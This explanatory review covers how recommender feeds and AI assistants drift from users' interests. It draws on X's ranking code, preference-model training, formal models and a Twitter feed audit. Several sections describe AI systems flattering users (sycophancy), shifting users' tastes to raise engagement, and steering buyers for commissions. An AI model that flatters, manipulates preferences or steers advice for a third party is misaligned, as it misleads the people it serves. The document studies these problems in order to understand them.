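# How recommender and assistant algorithms diverge from users' interests, and what this does to trust, satisfaction and wellbeing

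## What these systems optimise, and what counts as a user's interest

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as posts in a social media feed or the next video on YouTube. An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a conversational AI system that answers, advises or acts for a user. Companies tune both on signals they can record in bulk. For recommenders these are mostly forms of engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and time spent. For assistants they include people's ratings of answers. Nobody can record in bulk whether seeing a post or following advice left someone better off, so the systems optimise a proxy, which is a measurable substitute for what matters.

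Proxies of this kind are often roughly right, since people do click on things that interest them and give a thumbs-up to answers that helped. But a proxy can diverge from users' interests, and a system tuned hard on it then favours what scores well over what serves users. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, stresses that this is not a malfunction, since the system does what its builders trained it to do, and that better prediction does not fix it. How far the two diverge, and whether this leaves anyone worse off, has to be measured. Studies often find clear gaps for single posts and answers, while the measured effects on wellbeing are often small or absent.

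### Ranking a feed

The best-documented feed is the "For You" timeline on X, formerly Twitter, because the company has published parts of its ranking code several times since March 2023. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages in the 2025 version. When a user opens the app, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from other accounts. Machine-learning models score each candidate. Filters applied before and after scoring remove posts that are too old, have already been seen, or seem unsafe. Finally, the software mixes the remaining posts with advertisements.

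The scoring stage decides most of the order. For each candidate, a model predicts the probability that this particular user will like it, reply to it, repost it and so on. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write the sum as

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

where each p is a predicted probability and each w is the weight on that action. In the weights that Twitter published in 2023, a reply counted 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. Unwelcome actions, such as reporting a post, carry negative weights. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer and have nothing to do with how many likes or reports a post has already collected. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August 2026 code, uses this to correct a popular error: a report weighs −234 and a like 0.5,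 but one report does not cancel 468 likes. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability would hardly register without a large weight.

The sum can work against the user's interests, as this example with invented weights and probabilities shows. A system is choosing between two posts for the feed of Ruth, a schoolteacher. One is a set of photographs from a friend's walk, and the other is a stranger's post calling teachers lazy.

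| Action | Invented weight | Probability for the photographs | Probability for the insult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| "Not interested" | −20 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| **Score** | | **0.36** | **0.62** |

The insult ranks first, even though Ruth is fifteen times as likely to like the photographs, because there is an 8% chance that she will reply to it. Every prediction in the table could be accurate, but the sum does not account for why she replies. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) points out that people engage with some posts because they agree and with others because they are angry. A platform that treats all engagement as interest will show them more of both. If Ruth replies, her reply becomes training data, and the model will predict a higher chance that she replies to the next insult.

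The probabilities are forecasts, but the weights are the company's judgement of what each reaction is worth. With the numbers above, the photographs would come first if the reply weight fell below about 6.3. X cut its reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0 in the weights it published in August 2026, but this may have changed the ranking less than the size of the cut suggests. When Li and Gao put the new weights into their simulation of X's 2023 ranking system, the order of posts hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.995 with the old order). They put more blame on adding the weighted probabilities together, which lets a surplus of one reaction make up for a lack of another at a fixed rate. They also class replies as thoughtful engagement, because a reply takes reading and writing, but Ruth's would be impulsive and angry. A count of replies does not separate the two kinds.

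X is unusual in publishing any of this. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites press reports that TikTok's system predicted watch time, likes and comments, which suggests a similar design. Even for X, outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code that runs, and Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places where the 2025 code depended on a model, list or setting that the release left out. In August 2026 X released more, including the code that affects a post's visibility, according to *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026). The weights also change, so any published weight is best read as applying only to its release. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a commentator who follows each release, reads the code from after 24 November as weighting a like at 0.708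 and "not interested" at −55.72, compared with −43.2 for "not interested" in August.

### Tuning an assistant

An assistant starts as a language model that a company has trained on a very large body of text. The company then collects human judgements of its answers. Raters compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, or users press thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict these judgements and gives any answer a score. In the usual formulation, the difference between two scores fixes the predicted chance that a person will prefer answer A to answer B:

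P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. In the last step, the company trains the assistant further, using the preference model's score as the reward, so high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent without anyone having to read the new answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers now also train on text generated from written specifications of how the assistant should behave, but that human feedback remains central.

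Rating an answer is a more conscious judgement than reacting to a feed, which ought to help. But raters usually mark an answer soon after reading it, before anyone has acted on the advice, so most collections of ratings capture short-term preferences, as Sharma and colleagues point out. Raters also cannot reward accuracy they are unable to check. Suppose Ruth asks an assistant to look over her reply to the stranger. One answer tells her the reply is fair and devastating, and another tells her that she has the salary figure wrong and might wait a day before sending it. She could easily give the first one the thumbs-up. If enough people rate that way, training pushes the assistant towards sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse.

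### Four meanings of "the user's interest"

Whether a system works against Ruth's interest depends on how we define her interest. Researchers use at least four measures, and her evening scores differently on each.

A user opens an app at nine, meaning to look for fifteen minutes, and closes it at twenty to eleven. In that time she writes three replies to an insult, looks at her friend's photographs for four seconds, and saves a long talk on medieval bridges but doesn't play it.

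If a user spends longer on an insult than on anything else in her feed, her behaviour favours the insult. Economists use the term "revealed preference" for what a person's behaviour supposedly shows they want. Milli and colleagues describe ranking by engagement as optimising for revealed preferences.

Her *stated preference*, what she says she wants when asked, is the reverse. Milli and colleagues measured stated preferences by asking 806 Twitter users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Ruth would answer no to the insult and yes to the photographs and the bridges.

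Her *judgement after the fact* is more mixed. The next morning she regrets the lost hour and a half, but she is glad that another teacher joined the argument and told her about a pay review she had missed. So she now values part of a thread that she would have marked for removal in a survey. Later judgement can also turn against something a person asked for. In some of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed, people had sent personal messages drafted by the assistant and afterwards regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had requested the drafts and sent them, so a log of their behaviour up to that point would look like success.

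*Wellbeing* is how well a person's life is going. Researchers usually measure it with survey scales of mood, life satisfaction, anxiety or loneliness. Ruth is tired and short with her class that day, but when a survey asks a month later how satisfied she is with her life, she gives the same seven out of ten as before.

All of these measures can be disputed. Behaviour is useful evidence because it takes some effort, or at least time, and doesn't depend on self-knowledge. But impulsive behaviour may be over-represented in what a system learns. Lerman argues that fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered ones because they are more frequent and more alike across people. Some theorists model the user as an impulsive self and a reflective self, where the platform has data only on their joint behaviour. Behaviour also depends on what the system shows people. Lerman cites the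 2006 MusicLab experiment, in which participants chose among songs by unknown artists, ranked by earlier downloads. The same song could be a hit in one copy of the site and a flop in another, and quality predicted popularity poorly.

Surveys have a different fault, which is that people may describe the tastes they would like to have. Ruth may sincerely say that she wants talks on medieval bridges and never play one, and a feed built on her answers might bore her. Milli and colleagues consider a serious defence of using engagement. If a ranked feed contains more emotional posts than a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts newest first, the ranking may be exploiting a reflex. It may also be serving a real taste that users have no setting to express, since they can choose whom to follow but not which of those accounts' posts to see. Comparing the two feeds does not show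 which explanation is right, so Milli and colleagues also asked users.

Hindsight distorts later judgement. If the other teacher had not turned up, Ruth would probably have called the whole evening a waste, though her decision to stay online would have been no better or worse. Wellbeing comes closest to what most people mean by a person's good, but it changes slowly and has many causes besides apps, so a real effect of one feed is hard to detect. It also leaves out things people knowingly give up some comfort for, such as staying up for election results.

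A disagreement about who should decide what counts as a user's interest underlies the measurement problems. Lerman wants researchers to measure wellbeing directly alongside behaviour, and wants limits on what platforms may optimise. Sharma and colleagues also distrust short-term approval, but they hold that people must discover their own values, and that an assistant which substitutes its judgement for the user's risks disempowering the user, even if the aim is to help. Their objection would apply to a company that overrode Ruth's clicks to raise her life-satisfaction score. The case against a system is strongest when people's stated preferences, later judgements and wellbeing all conflict with what the system delivers. When these conflict with one another, as Ruth's do, choosing one of them as her real interest is partly a moral decision that more data will not settle.

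### Satisfaction and trust

Satisfaction is a user's own rating of an item, an answer or the service. The rating depends heavily on what the question covers and when it is asked. A user could dislike half the posts she sees and still rate the app highly because her friends are on it.

Trust is a user's belief that a system is competent (performance trust) or that it has integrity (moral trust). A user can have one without the other, for example by relying on a map app to find the quickest route while suspecting that it favours restaurants that pay for placement. Trust is warranted only if the system has the competence or integrity the user believes it has, so a high trust score can be a bad sign. Suppose an assistant gets 70 of every 100 tax questions right, and users act on 95 of the 100 answers. At least 25 of the answers they act on are wrong. If the company makes the assistant sound warmer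 and more certain, and users start to act on all 100, trust has gone up but more people file wrong returns, so they would be better off trusting the assistant less.

Some real users defer much further than that. Sharma and colleagues describe conversations in which people addressed Claude by titles such as "Master", asked permission for everyday decisions and wrote "you know better than me". These users would presumably report high trust and satisfaction in a survey. The same work warns against treating deference as harmful in itself, and asks instead whether it leads people to false beliefs, or to judgements and actions at odds with their own values. A trust score therefore means little without a separate check on how the system performs.

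### Effect sizes and randomisation

Studies in this field use many different scales, so researchers often report results in standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of an outcome across people. If life satisfaction averages 7 out of 10 with an SD of 2, an effect of 0.1 SD is a fifth of a point. On a bell-shaped scale, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile, and an effect of 0.5 SD would move them to about the 69th. If one person in twenty drops by a full SD and nobody else changes, the average falls by only 0.05 SD, so a small average effect can hide a large effect on a few people. Some studies use a spread across things other than people. Milli and colleagues report effects in SDs of the tweets in the chronological feed, so 0.2 SD in their results describes a difference between tweets and cannot be compared directly with 0.2 SD of people's wellbeing.

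Heavy users of social media might be lonelier than light users because the app makes them lonely, or because lonely people open it more. Randomisation can separate these explanations. If researchers randomly assign some people to keep the ranked feed and others to get a different one, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody measured, so any later difference beyond chance comes from the feed. The result holds for the people who took part and for as long as the trial ran. A trial can also miss effects that reach everyone at once. If half of Ruth's colleagues spend their evenings on the same online argument, she will still hear about it in the staffroom even if she alone is moved to a chronological feed.

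## Formal models of how optimisation can work against the user

A randomised trial can show that a feed left people worse off, but often not how. Formal models offer possible explanations. Each uses a few equations to describe a user and a system, and to derive what happens as the system maximises its proxy. In some models, the system infers the user's preferences incorrectly. In others, it changes those preferences, or its owner earns money from someone paying to influence the user. The models leave out most of what real people and companies do. They can show that a kind of harm is possible and under what conditions, but estimating how often it happens requires data.

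### An impulsive self and a reflective self

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) builds a model of online feeds around the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, but it records only their behaviour, so it treats a longer session as a sign of a happier user.

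The user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective self decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to stay whenever the impulsive self lets go. Four numbers describe how they interact:

- *p*, the moreishness of the content, is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self.
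- *q*, its span, is the chance after each item that the reflective self still wants more.
- *v*, its value, is what an item is worth on average to the reflective self while that interest lasts.
- *W* is what the same time would be worth away from the app.

The reflective self wants 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them is worth v − W more than doing something else. Once its interest runs out, the user would like to leave, but she can do so only when an item fails to hook her impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) unwanted items on average, each of which costs her W and gives her nothing. So

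expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

where utility means what the session is worth to the reflective self, over and above the alternative. If the second formula comes out negative, the reflective self foresees this and doesn't open the app, so both quantities are zero.

Suppose Ruth, the schoolteacher, gets 3 units of value from each post she wants to see and would get 1 from spending the same time elsewhere. With a span of 0.8, she wants five posts.

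| Feed | p | q | Session length (posts) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 20 |
| More moreish | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 5 |
| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| As moreish as she will put up with | 0.91 | 0.8 | 15 | 0 |

Two of these feeds produce sessions of ten posts and look identical in a log of session lengths, but Ruth gets four times as much from one as from the other. If the platform makes the feed even slightly more moreish than in the last row, she stops using it. A company that raised moreishness step by step while watching session length would see engagement climb steadily and then drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting with the highest engagement always leaves the user with zero utility.

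Moreish content can also be better content, though. Suppose v rises with p, so that v = 3 + p. Ruth is then best off with a moreishness of about 0.55, which gives her 11.5 from a session of about six posts, compared with 10 from a feed with no moreishness. But session length keeps growing until p reaches about 0.94, where she sees nearly twenty posts and again gets nothing out of them. Engagement is therefore a good guide to what serves her only until p reaches about 0.55.

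Maximising engagement lowers utility, compared with the best available feed, in two situations. The most engaging feed may be more moreish than the best one, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item. The second can happen even if she has no impulsive self, for example when she watches a long series of tutorial videos but one short video would have answered her question. In the salad case, where no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value, the most engaging feed is close to the best. Suppose no post had a moreishness above 0.05, every post was worth between 2.9 and 3.1, and Ruth's best session was still five posts long. Maximising engagement would then lower her utility by at most about 1.2, out of a possible 10 or so.

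If a site shows ten thumbnails and each has an independent 10% chance of tempting the user's impulsive self, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. A longer menu also gives the reflective self more to choose from, so cutting it to one item doesn't solve the problem. In Kleinberg and colleagues' calculations, the menu that maximised engagement tended to be longer than the one that served the user best, but in one case it was shorter.

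The model counts only what the reflective self values, so anyone who thinks impulsive pleasures count for something will see a smaller loss in the same numbers. It also assumes that Ruth knows how her visits turn out on average. Because she can stay away, the worst the feed can do in the long run is waste enough of her time to cancel out the app's benefits. People who underestimate how easily they get hooked don't have that protection. Nor do people who come across a video embedded in another site or a friend's message, since their reflective self never got to decide on the visit. The model also leaves out habit formation, so heavy use this month doesn't make next month's feed any harder to leave.

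### Popular and niche items

Engagement and utility can diverge even for a user with no inner conflict. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) models a user who always picks the best item on offer, but whose click counts the same whether she quite liked the item or loved it.

On each visit the platform shows two items, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth about 1 to everybody. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and a great deal to a few fans, with an average of zero. If one user in a hundred is a fan, a niche item is worth 99 to that fan. Choices are partly random, so a user who sees two popular items picks one of them on about 84% of visits. For a fan, niche items would raise that figure to nearly 100% and the value of a visit from about 2 to about 99, but engagement data don't show the increase in value.

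The platform doesn't know who the fans are, and it can only find out by showing niche items to people who mostly won't click on them. Besbes and colleagues prove that if fans are rare enough, the policy with the highest engagement never shows a niche item to anyone. Their proposed policy, PEAR, starts by showing each user one item of each kind and keeps an estimate of the chance that she is a fan. If she passes over the niche item, the estimate drops and she gets popular items from then on. About nine in ten non-fans pass it over the first time, so most people go back to getting popular items after a single visit.

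For a platform that optimises only for the present visit, this reduces engagement by 10.6% and raises utility by 29.3%. For one that values each visit at 99% of the previous one, engagement falls by only 0.12%, because the trial is soon over, and utility rises by 53.4%.

A real service is unlikely to see a gain of 53%, because the figure relies on the assumption that niche items become more valuable to fans as fans become rarer (if one user in a thousand is a fan, that user gets a utility of 999). Nearly all of the gain goes to those few people. The small loss of engagement is more believable, since it depends mainly on the platform being able to test a niche item in one slot while showing a popular item in the other. Besbes and colleagues also simulated a platform that had no data on users' tastes at the start, with those tastes spread more smoothly. A similar policy again reduced long-run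 engagement only slightly and raised utility, as long as only a small minority enjoyed the niche items.

### What it costs users to steer

Users can push back against an algorithm by refusing what they don't want, and *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) analyses when doing so benefits them. Suppose Ruth wants calm music while she marks homework, but the music service could also play a singer she loves, who distracts her and keeps her listening for longer. If she listens every time the singer comes up, the service has no reason to stop playing those songs. She can teach it to stop by skipping them, but each time she skips, she misses a song she would have partly enjoyed.

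In this model Ruth's reflective self decides whether to listen and her impulsive self decides for how long. If most other users are happy with the singer, so that the system starts out strongly inclined to play those songs, refusing pays only if

planning horizon > r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

where r is the reward from each kind of music and the horizon is roughly the number of recommendations she plans ahead for. With rewards of 10 and 8, she has to look five recommendations ahead. With 10 and 9.5, she has to look twenty ahead. If her horizon is shorter than that, she does best by giving in, and the system goes on serving its own objective. When people with her tastes are common among the users, it is enough that she would refuse some of the time.

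A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance. Suppose the singer holds Ruth's attention for twice as long as calm music does, the rewards are 10 and 8, and each press takes 1 away from her reward. The button then reduces the horizon she needs from 5 to 3.5. She can use it to show what she wants and still listen to some of the songs. Shirali assumes that users know their own rewards and that the system understands their strategy perfectly. Real users rarely know what a button does, and a button that barely affects the ranking wouldn't help them.

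### Objectives that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) do not model human psychology in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They assume that people value several attributes of the world, that the system's objective includes only some of them, and that limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes.

One of their examples is a feed with four valued attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. The feed's total value is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to no more than 100, a limit that represents scarce attention and screen space. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality because these are the easiest to measure. The table starts with a chronological feed, and the numbers for each stage are invented to fit these rules.

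| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Wellbeing | Proxy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. The total rises at first, because the early trade-offs are good, but ends up lower than it started. Diversity and wellbeing fall to their minimum because the system can convert any remaining amount of either into a little more revenue. The total eventually falls below its starting point whichever pair of attributes is rewarded.

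The designers' total includes revenue, which they count as a benefit but users presumably don't. Without the revenue column, the sum is 15 at the start, 15 partway and 9 at the later stage, so users are already worse off by the time the designers' total peaks.

In this example the damage stops when diversity and wellbeing reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the general case can be worse. If the omitted attributes can fall far enough, optimising any fixed, incomplete objective eventually pushes the total below any given level. The main condition is that pushing any attribute too far must be either impossible or not worth the sacrifice. This condition is met if each further increase in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources than the last. The theorem describes a system that optimises without end, so a company that tunes a feed for a year may still be in the stage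 where everyone gains.

They also show two ways to avoid this problem. A system could keep everything its objective omits at current levels, though its designers would first have to know what they had left out. Or people could revise the objective regularly so that it always covers what matters most at the time. This works as long as the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people revise the objective.

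### Systems that change what people want

In the models so far, users have fixed tastes. But what someone watches this week affects what she likes next week, and a system that optimises for reward over time can increase that reward by influencing her tastes.

Suppose a system picks Ruth's videos for two evenings. Tonight she would give 5 units of engagement to history talks and 3 to clips of people shouting at each other. Watching the clips tonight would change her tastes, so that tomorrow she would give 9 units to the clips and 2 to the talks.

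| Plan | Tonight | Tomorrow | Total engagement | Total by her original tastes | Total by her changed tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talks both evenings | 5 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Shouting both evenings | 3 | 9 | 12 | 6 | 18 |

A system that optimises for tonight alone shows her the talks. One that optimises for the total across both evenings shows her the shouting, because the resulting change in her tastes makes that total higher. This can happen without anyone programming the system to manipulate her.

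In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) give reasons why a recommender could get more engagement from some tastes than from others. There may be more content to match them, or strong tastes may produce more engagement than mild ones. Carroll and colleagues then trained two recommenders on simulated users. The one that planned ahead scored 7.49 for engagement, and the short-sighted one scored 5.71. When they scored the same choices by the tastes users had started with, the one that planned ahead scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one scored 1.99. Both shifted users' tastes, but the short-sighted one shifted them less.

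That experiment shows that ordinary training finds an incentive to shift users' tastes if one exists, but not that real feeds shift them. The researchers guaranteed the incentive by building the simulation so that users with certain tastes would behave more predictably and yield more engagement. As a remedy, they tested rewarding the system for choices that would have suited users' original tastes and the tastes they would have developed with random recommendations. The score by original tastes rose to 6.21, but engagement fell to 5.28, nearly a third less than under the unrestricted planner, so a company that competes on engagement might not adopt the remedy voluntarily.

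Making systems short-sighted may be a simpler cure, but it is unreliable, as *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows. In one of its examples, a system can show conspiracy videos to a man called Bob, who rates this at −100 at first and at +100 once the videos have converted him. The system's total reward is −100 after one showing, zero after two and positive from the third onwards. The paper also proves that when a person's tastes can change only once, and permanently, any system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change if it raises the best long-run average reward. A short horizon would protect Bob. But clickbait brings clicks now and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system serves it and a longer-sighted one learns not to. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

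### Whose preferences count when preferences change

The talks are better for Ruth according to her original tastes, by 10 to 6, but the shouting is better according to her changed tastes, by 18 to 4. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for resolving such conflicts and find a serious fault in each.

Judging every moment by the person's tastes at that moment is the rule that favoured shouting by 12 to 10, even though it sounds fair. Judging everything by her final tastes is worse, since it justifies any change she ends up approving of. The paper compares the usual way of training assistants on ratings to this rule, and suggests that sycophancy can be understood as a result of it.

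Optimising for a person's original tastes would protect Bob if he started using the system before he came to believe in conspiracy theories. If he already believed in them, the system would pull him back every time he began to doubt. The same rule could also push a man who dreams of being a poet into writing poetry permanently, even though he would hate the life. Another rule uses the tastes that people would have developed without the system, so it doesn't allow the system to help anyone change for the better. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to no system at all, and in Bob's case the only such policy is to do nothing.

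The equations can't determine whether a change in someone's preferences is good for them. If the conspiracy videos were piano lessons that a child resists at first and later loves, Bob's numbers would describe good teaching. The same problem arises for assistants. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for junk food, then later tells it to forget that and order a burger. Carroll and colleagues take some comfort from the fact that people usually do an acceptable job of helping friends whose wishes change, without having a theory of which wishes count.

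### Advisers paid by sellers

A recommender can also work against its users simply because someone else is paying. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) studies a platform that sells two products and earns more from one of them. A simplified version of the model shows how far the platform can steer its users.

Suppose Ruth needs a printer. She already knows printer B, which is worth £60 to her. Printer A is worth £100 if it suits her and nothing if it doesn't, and only A pays the platform a commission. The platform decides which printer she sees first, and going on to the other costs her £10 in time and bother. If the platform always puts A first, she learns nothing from its position. Unless the reviews settle whether A suits her, she buys it if she thinks the chance is at least 50%, because going on to B would leave her with £60 − £10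 = £50. At exactly 50%, she gets £50 on average from A, but would have got £60 if B had come first. The platform can therefore cost her up to £10, the same amount it costs her to look further.

Some buyers are captives, who have no time or energy to look further and take the first option offered. If A has only a 10% chance of suiting them, they lose £50 on average. On this reasoning, anything that makes checking harder makes it easier for a paid adviser to act against the buyer's interests. An assistant that gives a single confident answer instead of a list might well make checking harder.

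Requiring the platform to reveal how it ranks products has mixed effects in this model. When A has a moderate chance of suiting people, a platform with a transparent ranking does best by making first place a sign of a good match, and buyers gain. When A is unlikely to suit people, the platform does best by making first place a sign of a poor match, which sends buyers on to the other product. Captives can't move on, so they end up with the worse match more often than before. If the platform can also make separate, transparent recommendations, it can inform buyers through those, so it goes back to always putting A first and the benefit of a transparent ranking disappears.

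A model of a single purchase leaves out the adviser's reputation. *On the Pricing of Recommendations and Recommending Strategically* (2009) considers a selfish, paid recommender whose audience becomes more likely to ignore it after every bad recommendation. In a simple version of this trade-off, users who leave never return. Suppose an honest recommendation earns the adviser 1 and a steered one earns 3, and 5% of users leave after each honest recommendation. An honest adviser earns 1/0.05 = 20 from the average user. If 20% leave after each steered recommendation, steering earns 3/0.20 = 15, so honesty is more profitable. If only 10% leave, steering earns 30. The break-even point is 15%. In general, steering is more profitable if it raises earnings per recommendation by a larger factor than it raises the rate at which users leave.

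A user who never finds out that another printer would have suited her better has no reason to leave, so competition between platforms does little unless users can detect poor recommendations. *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation* (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) models a personal AI agent that collects recommendations from several platforms and picks one for its user. The platforms can't change their products but can exaggerate how well those products fit the user. If the agent never checks these claims, it is an equilibrium for every platform to claim a perfect match, because no platform would gain by claiming less on its own. The agent then has to choose at random, so the user can expect only the average fit of the products on offer.

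Suppose now that the agent compares each claim with what the user got, and marks down that platform's later claims accordingly. This helps, but it takes time because each purchase tests only one platform. Say there are ten platforms, all claiming to be worth 1 to the user. Her old platform is worth 0.5, one newcomer is worth 1, and the other eight are worth nothing. Over the first five purchases she averages at most 0.3, less than the 0.5 she would have got by staying with her old platform. The number of purchases needed to guarantee a gain grows in proportion to the number of platforms. The guarantee also fails if platforms vary their exaggeration too much, as one might by building up a record of accurate claims and then exploiting it with exaggerated ones.

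Zheng and colleagues simulated two markets. In an artificial one, users whose agents checked claims were better off by the end than if they had stayed on their original platform. In one based on Amazon data, the checks corrected some of the exaggeration, but users still did worse on average than if they had stayed. Even these mixed results depend on users learning exactly what each purchase was worth, which is plausible for a film but much less so for a pension.

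A more biased adviser can sometimes be better for buyers, because sellers adjust to the bias. *Information Intermediaries in Monopolistic Screening* (2026) models an adviser who favours high-quality products and a seller who designs the product range around that bias. Buyers are better off with a barely biased adviser than with an extremely biased one, but when two advisers are closer in bias, buyers can be better off with the more biased one. In *Platform Recommendation and Competition in Search Markets* (2026), a platform that earns money from advertising and commissions has to keep consumers willing to search. It can sometimes increase its earnings by changing the mix of products consumers come across while leaving them just as well off, possibly at the expense of low-quality sellers.

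The details of the market can even reverse an effect. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) reports simulations of all sixteen combinations of four biases that a platform and its sellers could exploit. Position bias, the tendency to favour a product because of its place in the list, caused consumer harm of 29.4% by itself, compared with 37.1% for all four biases together. When only manipulation by sellers was switched on, consumers were 10.3% better off, because the sellers' efforts undercut the platform.

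### What data could contradict

The two-selves model predicts how satisfaction changes with session length. If moreishness is higher than span, satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, at least beyond a certain length; if span is higher, it eventually rises. So if a service's users are happiest with their longest sessions, its moreishness probably doesn't exceed its span. Reminders to take a break should shorten sessions a lot where content is moreish and hardly at all elsewhere, and people should be more satisfied afterwards. If they leave earlier and feel worse for it, the reminder has cut into time they wanted to spend on the service.

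In the same model, a feed that a company has pushed to the limit of moreishness is worth about zero to its users, so people who give it up for a month should end up roughly as well off as before. If they were much better off, the assumption that users can foresee what a visit will do to them would be doubtful, and if they were much worse off, the feed must have been far from that limit.

Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar's argument would fail for a service that mixed in niche items and found no minority of users who liked them. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model implies that as a company optimises a feed further, the qualities it doesn't measure should at some point start to fall while the measured ones keep rising. If both kept rising, that would count against the model, but only over the range of optimisation the company had tried.

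Researchers could test for preference change by randomly assigning people to a recommender that plans ahead, a short-sighted one or a random one, and later letting them all choose from the same set of items. If planning ahead creates the incentive that Carroll and co-authors describe, the first group's tastes should move furthest, and towards whatever earns the most engagement. Equal movement in all three groups would mean that people's tastes drift with or without the incentive.

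The paid-adviser models predict that commissions influence a platform's rankings. When a commission changes, the order of products should change too, unless the better-paid product was already on top. If the better-paid product suits buyers badly, those who find it easy to compare products should end up with it less often than those who don't. These models would describe a platform poorly if its rankings stayed the same through large changes in commission, even if its users suspected that commissions influenced them.

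## Audits comparing feeds with what users say they want

The two-selves model implies that a feed can hold people's attention with posts they would rather not see. To check whether real feeds do this, researchers record what a deployed system shows people, without changing it, and compare this with what the same people say they want. Some audits ask users about each post, while others ask users what they value in life and examine which values the posts express. On Twitter, now X, users mostly wanted the posts that the ranking chose, though less so for political posts. A later audit found that the ranking leaned slightly against users' values.

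### Rating the posts in two feeds

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a Chrome extension that copied the first ten posts from their ranked feed and covered the page so that they couldn't read the posts yet. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest posts from the participant's chronological feed. Participants then rated the posts from both feeds, mixed together in random order. Many took part more than once, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds.

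For every post, participants rated how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the post made them feel. They also said whether they wanted to see posts like it, with "indifferent" as an option alongside yes and no. If they considered a post political, they said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and whether it changed how they felt about people on the left and right.

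| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| All posts: wanted | 63% | 65% |
| All posts: unwanted | 13% | 13% |
| Political posts: wanted | 60% | 56% |
| Political posts: unwanted | 16% | 22% |
| Political posts: author seemed angry | 52% | 62% |
| Political posts: hostile to the other side | 37% | 44% |

Participants slightly preferred the ranked feed overall (0.06 SD), but they rated its political posts lower than those in the chronological feed (−0.18 SD). Political posts were about equally common in the two feeds, so the ranking changed which ones people saw. Across all topics, posts in the ranked feed were angrier (0.47 SD), more partisan (0.24 SD) and more hostile to the other side (0.24 SD). Some of these differences are small in absolute terms. The ranked feed had 11.6 hostile posts per 100, compared with 8.5 in the chronological feed.

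Readers felt angrier after posts from the ranked feed (0.27 SD) and worse about their political opponents (−0.17 SD). They also felt slightly happier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked feed would leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back, and the researchers assumed people would return to a feed that cheered them up.

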